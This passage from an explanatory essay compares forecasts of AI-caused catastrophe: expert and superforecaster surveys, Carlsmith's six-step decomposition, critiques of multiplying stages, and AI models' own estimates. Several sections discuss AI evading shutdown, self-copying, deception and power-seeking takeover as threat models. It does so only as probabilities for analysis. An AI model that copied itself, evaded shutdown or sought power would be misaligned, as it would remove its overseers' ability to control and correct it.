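The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers used those answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "no". The table shows the medians for six questions.

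| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: worried | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no | Worried group's risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without a bug | 70% | 65% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 25% / 16% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
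| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |

The first of these events has now happened. The list included the unsolved Millennium problems, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count. The sceptics had thought this event twice as likely as the worried group had. Their own answers imply that the median sceptic's estimate should now be 0.12% and the median worried participant's 20%, so even a very surprising achievement in AI leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. The sceptics' answers to this question are very close to those of the forecaster who gives catastrophe the same probability under both models.

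The third crux, whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, was the best for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake at 0.2% and a worried participant called Yael at 22.9%. A "yes" would widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no", which both thought more likely, would narrow it to 19 points. On average, they expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%.

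The effect is so small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of putting it at 1% or above in 2030, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Ambiguous wording may also have weakened the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether evading shutdown meant renting spare servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

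Participants' predictions of how they would react are not very reliable. They had ten minutes or less for most questions and about an hour for a few. One question appeared in both the short and long forms. It was about two AI-caused disasters, the second at least ten times as large as the first. When worried participants had ten minutes to think, their median answer was that such disasters would raise their estimate to 37%, but when they had an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. One person's answer was 90% and another's was 6%.

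For both the sceptics and the worried group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If well-known safety researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of good new evidence.

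### Where the two sides really differed

The sceptics and the worried group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of such AI gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, so almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives.

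The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of jobs that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, while the worried group gave 4%. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. When the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%.

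Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will die out within a lifetime, while the worried group thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent. The worried group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, and the sceptics put more trust in precedent and evidence of actual harm.

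Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this last difference. One thought it came from the positions people were defending, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another accepted that but said it didn't help the worried group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That reader thought that if such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records, it is probably not good enough.

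That is a fair point, but 0.12% still looks too confident. A sceptic whose own arguments implied no risk would still reach 0.12% by giving the worried group's 20% a weight of just 0.6%. Few people can be 99.4% sure that they're right and a group of informed opponents is wrong on a question where nobody has a track record. If each side gave the other's figure a weight of 10%, the sceptics' estimate would rise to 2.1% and the worried group's would fall to 18%. As with the colliders, allowing for doubt changes the smaller estimate much more in proportion to its size.

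### Wider uncertainty or faster progress

A forecaster can respond in two ways to the forecasts of AI progress that turned out too low. They can decide that AI is harder to predict than they thought and spread their probabilities more widely in both directions, or they can decide that progress is faster than they thought and move the whole forecast earlier. The table shows how much the choice matters for someone whose beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive follow a bell curve.

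| Belief about the arrival date | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: centred on 2075, standard deviation 12 years | 2% | 98% |
| Wider: centred on 2075, standard deviation 25 years | 16% | 84% |
| Earlier: centred on 2065, standard deviation 12 years | 11% | 99.8% |

Either change makes advanced AI by 2050 several times more likely, so anyone who had called it nearly impossible has to raise their estimate. A wider spread lowers the chance of advanced AI by 2100, while the other change raises it, because a wider spread also makes very late dates more likely.

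For software and mathematics, the evidence favours moving the forecast earlier. Forecasters nearly always underestimated progress, whereas overconfidence alone should have led them to overestimate it about as often. Forecasters who moved their estimates earlier did well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* records that the 2023 results fell at Jacob Steinhardt's 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU, both near the middle of his forecasts, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). For robots and other physical technology, where forecasters have also been too optimistic, widening the range of the forecast seems better.

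Nobody has yet seen whether AI that matches humans at everything causes a catastrophe, so there is no such record for the conditional risk, the chance of a catastrophe if that AI is built. Someone who thinks 5% and 15% are equally likely to be the right figure should say 10%, just as they would if they were sure of 10%. But someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely should say about 5%, because the average depends almost entirely on the higher figure.

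It is much less clear whether faster progress should also raise the conditional risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a risk five times as high if progress is rapid. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 participants said it would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said neither. Those who would worry less argued that such growth would show people could control very capable AI.

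How far a low estimate should rise depends on why it was low. Andrew Ng was unworried because he thought dangerous AI was centuries away, and anyone who still relies on that view needs another reason for a low estimate. The sceptics in the 2023 study, however, already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so raising that to 100% while keeping the same risk of catastrophe if it is developed would increase their overall estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

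The sceptics' views on timing give them more reason to raise their estimate. When the organisers divided the thousand-year question about a broader set of bad outcomes into periods, the sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. The worried group gave 35%, 3% and 1%. If the danger depends on what AI can do, and the capabilities the sceptics expected next century arrive in this one, their first two figures add up to a risk of about 20% before 2100.

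## Splitting the path to catastrophe into steps

In the 2023 study, both sides thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century and disagreed about what would happen next. A single figure for the total risk hides that kind of disagreement. Forecasters can bring it out by listing conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying. For three conditions,

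P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This method is called decomposition. The formula is always true, so mistakes can come only from the numbers people put into it or from their choice of conditions.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose power to AI by 2070. He focused on systems that can beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

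| Step, given that the earlier ones hold | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
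| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained each figure. He put the third step at only 40% partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems, and lawsuits and regulation to deter companies from using them. On the fifth step, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, but he thought a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

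Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive. To estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, a forecaster would have to replace his last step with the chance that a takeover kills a tenth of humanity within five years. If that chance were one in three, the overall probability would be 1.8%.

The total is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Raising every probability by ten percentage points (capping the last at 100%) gives 12.7%, while lowering every one by ten points gives 1.6%. These totals differ by a factor of about eight, yet few people could justify or rule out such changes. A ten-point change matters most when a step's probability is low. Raising the fifth step alone from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising the second alone from 80% to 90% increases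 it by an eighth.

When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures for the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He announced this in brief notes added to the report, without giving a reason or new figures for the steps. If faster AI progress affected only the first step, it can't fully explain the increase, because setting that step to 100% gives just 7.9%. He must also have raised the probability of a later step, or his small allowance for scenarios that don't fit his list.

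### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

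Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, used this example to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to make three mistakes that lower the answer. They don't raise the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier stages having succeeded, they forget that the outcome may be reached in other ways, and they avoid probabilities near 100%. To match the markets, Silver would have needed figures like 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident at the time. A sceptic can also make the answer as low as they like by adding stages.

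Even someone who knows the formula can easily make the first mistake. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it's hard, each of three dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Before any step has happened, each has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second now has an 82% chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

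Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar objection to Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had split the chance of being frozen after death and later revived into about 30 steps. Kaufman replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. One reader doubted that anybody could properly adjust 30 probabilities for the success of earlier steps. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, a likely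 reason would be that the whole field had grown and prospered, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

Another reader, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, the programme that identified the first superforecasters, said its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. So the method can work well, at least for the short-range questions they answered.

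Carlsmith replied to this objection in his report that some outcomes do need many things to happen, and that using fewer steps can hide this. He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because he already had the six-step answer in mind, and he admits that it probably does little to remove the bias.

People who guess the overall probability directly can make the opposite mistake. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust it far enough. Six steps with an 80% chance each have only a 26% chance of all happening.

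### Other routes to the same outcome

Kahneman also found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. That matters here because Carlsmith's list covers only one kind of disaster. He calls his figure a lower bound even for AI that seeks power, since somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out disasters in which people use AI to cause harm.

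Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to cover every way AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They first separate unintentional from intentional killing, then sort the intentional cases by whether the intention came from a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system.

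The stories for these categories differ widely. In the story about unintentional catastrophe, robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. In the story about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically against any violation, and a small one escalates into a world war. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. None of these stories requires an AI system that schemes to take power.

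Some scenarios could fit more than one category, so Critch and Tsimerman suggest using the first that applies. Each scenario then counts only once, and the probabilities can be added. With invented figures of 1% for unintentional killing, 1% for states, 0.5% for institutions, 0.5% for individuals and 2% for AI systems, the total is 5%, so looking only at the largest category would miss more than half of the risk.

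Adding the probabilities of different routes to catastrophe overstates the total risk if more than one route can occur. If five independent dangers each have a 20% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 67%, not the 100% that addition would give.

That calculation is also a decomposition, but it lists everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, so any tendency to avoid high probabilities now makes the risk look larger. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% to every question would put the risk at 1.6% if asked about six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, but at 98.4% if asked about six conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive.

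Carlsmith also reworded his steps positively, estimating the chance that each would not happen. His answers, from 35% for the first to 5% for the last, gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, in line with his original estimate. But this version uses the same six steps, and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't happen. A list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive would have to include every danger it needs to avoid.

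Long lists of dangers can be misused in the same way as long lists of stages. If a forecaster who is reluctant to go below 1% for anything gives each of fifty independent routes to disaster a 1% chance, the total chance of disaster is about 39%, however far-fetched the routes are.

### Uncertainty about each step

So far each step has had a single probability, but people are often unsure whether the right figure is 10% or 90%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that accounting for this uncertainty lowers the estimated risk to about 1.6%. The essay, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, challenged the fund's 15% estimate.

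Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, assuming somebody builds AGI. The steps were similar to Carlsmith's, with an extra one to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

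Bates then took one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying all 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.6%.

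A smaller example shows why the averages differ so much. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9% and their mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 12.5%. Most of the products are small because a low figure at either step is enough to make the product low. The mean is larger because it includes the 81% case, in which both steps are likely.

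Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. The mean number of alien civilisations can mislead. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had 10 billion of them or none, the mean would be 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising. For the probability of a catastrophe, the mean is the right figure to use, so someone who thinks a 1% risk and a 49% risk are equally likely should put the overall risk at 25%.

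Several readers made this objection to the 1.6%, and it seems right. In Bates's results, about one simulated world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's forecasts of the same event, but Bates treats them as the risks in different worlds we might be living in.

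The random mixing causes a separate problem because it assumes that someone who gives a low probability for one step is no more likely to give a low one for the next. Suppose one person gives 20% for each of the six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's figures gives 0.006% and 53%, which average about 27%. If a computer picks each step's answer from one or the other at random, the mean falls to 2.8%, because almost every combination includes some of the first person's low figures.

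Bates conceded that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related, but argued from the survey data that the effect was modest. Keeping each person's answers together raised the mean from about 9.6% to about 17%, and the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric figure more, to about 7%, so the headline figure depended heavily on a few very low answers.

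The spread of results is more useful than the headline estimate. If the average risk is 10% because we are either fairly safe or in great danger, it's worth a lot of effort to find out which, and the right precautions may be very different in the two cases.

### Disagreements and missing steps

Bates's survey also shows how splitting the risk into steps can reveal where people disagree. The 14 respondents who described themselves as experts had an overall estimate of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The two averages were within seven percentage points of each other on five of the six steps. On the remaining step, the experts gave a 76% chance that AI that had started causing serious damage would go on to disempower humanity, while the whole group gave 57%. That step accounts for more than half of the gap between the overall estimates, so it is the one most worth debating.

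People can also agree on the overall risk for incompatible reasons. Suppose one person gives advanced AI a 95% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, while another gives it a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Both put the risk at about 5%. Once the AI exists, the first person's estimate is still about 5%, but the second person's rises to 50%.

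Splitting a risk into steps can't show that the list of steps is complete, and writers describing the same danger have chosen different steps. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) begins with humans creating an AI that can repeatedly improve itself and ends with a superintelligence using a decisive advantage over humanity. Carlsmith's list requires neither. Someone who thought rapid self-improvement was nearly impossible would get a tiny risk from the 2016 list but might still get 5% from Carlsmith's.

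Bates points out that the model also assumes people build AGI only once, which is easy to overlook because it isn't one of the steps. If they build many such systems, and controlling one does nothing to guarantee control of the next, the risk accumulates. If twenty independent systems each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 33%.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to rolling a die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, depending on the three unseen sides. A forecaster can reduce this kind of uncertainty only by looking for steps and routes missing from the list, not by improving the estimates for steps already on it.

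## Surveying experts and forecasters and combining their answers

A forecaster working alone can miss a step or a whole route to disaster that other people might notice. Over the past decade, organisers have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, assembled panels of experts and superforecasters, and most recently put the same questions to AI models. The results are hard to compare because different people answered questions about different disasters.

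### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that in 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that it wouldn't especially attract people worried about AI, and respondents received $50. About 15% took part, which gave 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in 2022 and 1,580 in December 2024.

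Everyone answered one question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that AI could outperform humans at every task. They also answered one of three versions of a second question, assigned at random. The first version was how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The second was how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The third was the same as the first but with a limit of 100 years. In 2023, the median answer was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two versions and the question about extremely bad outcomes.

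These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end or disempower humanity and so can't be more probable than all of them combined. Since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the groups that saw them should have held similar views on average. Mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster seem more likely by giving respondents a particular story to picture.

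Individual answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% among the 1,321 people who answered the first version. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the question.

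Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines in January 2024 presented these results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered disempowerment, and AI Impacts thinks extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. Some respondents wrote in about other dangers, which AI researchers often seem more concerned about.

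The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts reported that the forecast dates for human-level AI moved one to five decades closer, depending on the question, in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. This shift shouldn't change the answers about risk much unless faster progress is also more dangerous, because the question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that the AI exists, and the other risk questions asked in both 2022 and 2023 had no deadline. The version with a 100-year limit might have shown an effect, but AI Impacts added it only in 2023.

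Opinions could also have shifted somewhat without changing the median, because many people gave round numbers. So many answered exactly 5% that the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the median.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate with extreme promises and threats. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by the same team at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes the answers to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concludes that the existential threat is not what concerns most researchers.

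This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' result. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still be most worried about misinformation, which they might consider almost certain. An open question measures what comes to mind first and can't distinguish someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 5% from someone who thinks it is zero. According to AI Impacts, the larger survey also had a response rate of only 4%.

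### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about disasters by 2100, with explicit thresholds for the number of deaths. The table shows their median forecasts. For outcomes caused by AI, the expert median covers only the experts who specialised in AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
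| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap was nearly as wide for nuclear war, so specialist knowledge of AI may not fully explain the disagreement. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, a reader calculated that nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, or 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI seems to come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

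The tournament paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Several participants said in the same discussion that it was hard to have a real argument. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, usually waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. The team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Because there was so little real discussion, the two medians are close to what each group believed when it arrived.

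Not all good short-range forecasters think the risk is low. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate by Samotsvety, a team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, of a 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. It also cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe, which applies only if AI development goes ahead at full speed. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity will die.

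### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, gives the most recent expert medians for an AI-caused catastrophe. Most of its members do not build AI. An earlier LEAP report, *Wave 2* (2025), lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

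Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The experts' median answers were 0.3%, 2% and 5%, respectively. For 2100, the median was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The unconditional figures for 2030 and 2050 match a calculation that gives rapid progress a weight of about a quarter and treats all other progress as slow. The average expert had expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which is very close to that weight. The 2100 figure implies a weight of 37.5%. Medians don't have to add up like this, though, because the median respondent may differ from one question to the next.

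The panel's unconditional median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, about twice its median for AI alone.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is riskier because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't settle the forecast question because both models had already been released.

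Members of the public were less worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 35% chance of a major harm event by 2050, about half the probability that experts or superforecasters gave.

### The 2025 Delphi study

A Delphi study surveys the same experts several times, showing them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each of those risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

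The results look far more alarming than the panel's. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming cost-effective precautions, the experts lowered that estimate to 12% and the one for misaligned AI by eight points to 9%, but they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

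But "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy. By comparison, the death of a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, and the world produces more than $100 trillion a year. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting studies with much higher thresholds got probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

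The panel's question about major harm events, meaning AI-caused events with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, gives a closer comparison. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave higher probabilities to at least four of their 24 categories, including 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the centralization of power. Part of the difference may be that the Delphi experts could also count political harm and losses spread over several events.

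The 24 figures can't simply be combined into one. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

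### Asking AI models

AI models can answer the same questions much more cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which AI models publish new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits a probability with a short explanation. At its launch in September 2026, the dashboard took the median of the forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

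The table sets the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced the dashboard, beside the human panel's.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, no condition | AI models, no condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

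The AI models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the experts' figures for rapid progress, although the models could also take slow progress into account. Their figures also differed from each other, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. The models' median was only 0.01% for the next twelve months but 0.47% by the end of 2030. This implies that the risk grows quickly, averaging about fourteen times as much per year after the first twelve months.

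The models also estimated how the risk would change if AI improved faster than they forecast. Each one forecast the best score that any AI system would have on an index of capabilities six months later, then estimated the risk assuming a score at the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under that assumption, the risk of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. The human experts' figure for 2030 was about twelve times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The two results are compatible because AI matching the best humans by 2030 is a much larger change than a somewhat better score after six months.

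*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a broader survey, in which its author, Julian Kauk, put AI Impacts' first question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers' answers were five times as spread out. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate.

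These 241 opinions are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including earlier surveys. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models to express some views and avoid others. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, which may be because they understand the risk better or only because they have read more of the same published estimates.

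In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting. That success may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. Forecasters can demonstrate their accuracy only on questions that resolve soon, and many of those questions resemble past events for which a base rate exists. Questions about AI-caused catastrophe do not resolve soon and have no base rate. Superforecasters have no record on such events either, so matching them is weaker evidence of accuracy here than on other topics.

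The 1.42 figure depends on skill at answering conditional questions, which are another weak point for AI models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested models on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists he spoke to thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

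The third difficulty is predicting AI progress itself. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### Who is missing

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part, and their views could differ from those of the people who did. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as those who put it lower. If half of the respondents gave at least 5%, only a third of all the researchers contacted would put it that high. Only a 100% response rate would rule out this kind of bias, so the best evidence comes from comparing different kinds of respondents.

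There is fairly good evidence that worried volunteers didn't create the 5% median. AI Impacts found the same median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and who had little reason to join a survey to sound an alarm. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them. Women, who were about a tenth of the researchers contacted, took part at two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also took part less often but gave higher risks, so their absence would have lowered the result. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave them, too few to reveal much, though two objected to the effects they expected such research to have.

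The Delphi study is more exposed to this problem because people could nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Each expert also rated only risks in their own field, and someone who has spent years studying AI and weapons probably chose that subject because it worried them.

Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The event's question added that AI development would continue unimpeded, and the audience answered more than two years after the researchers, but much of the difference must come from who goes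 to such a talk.

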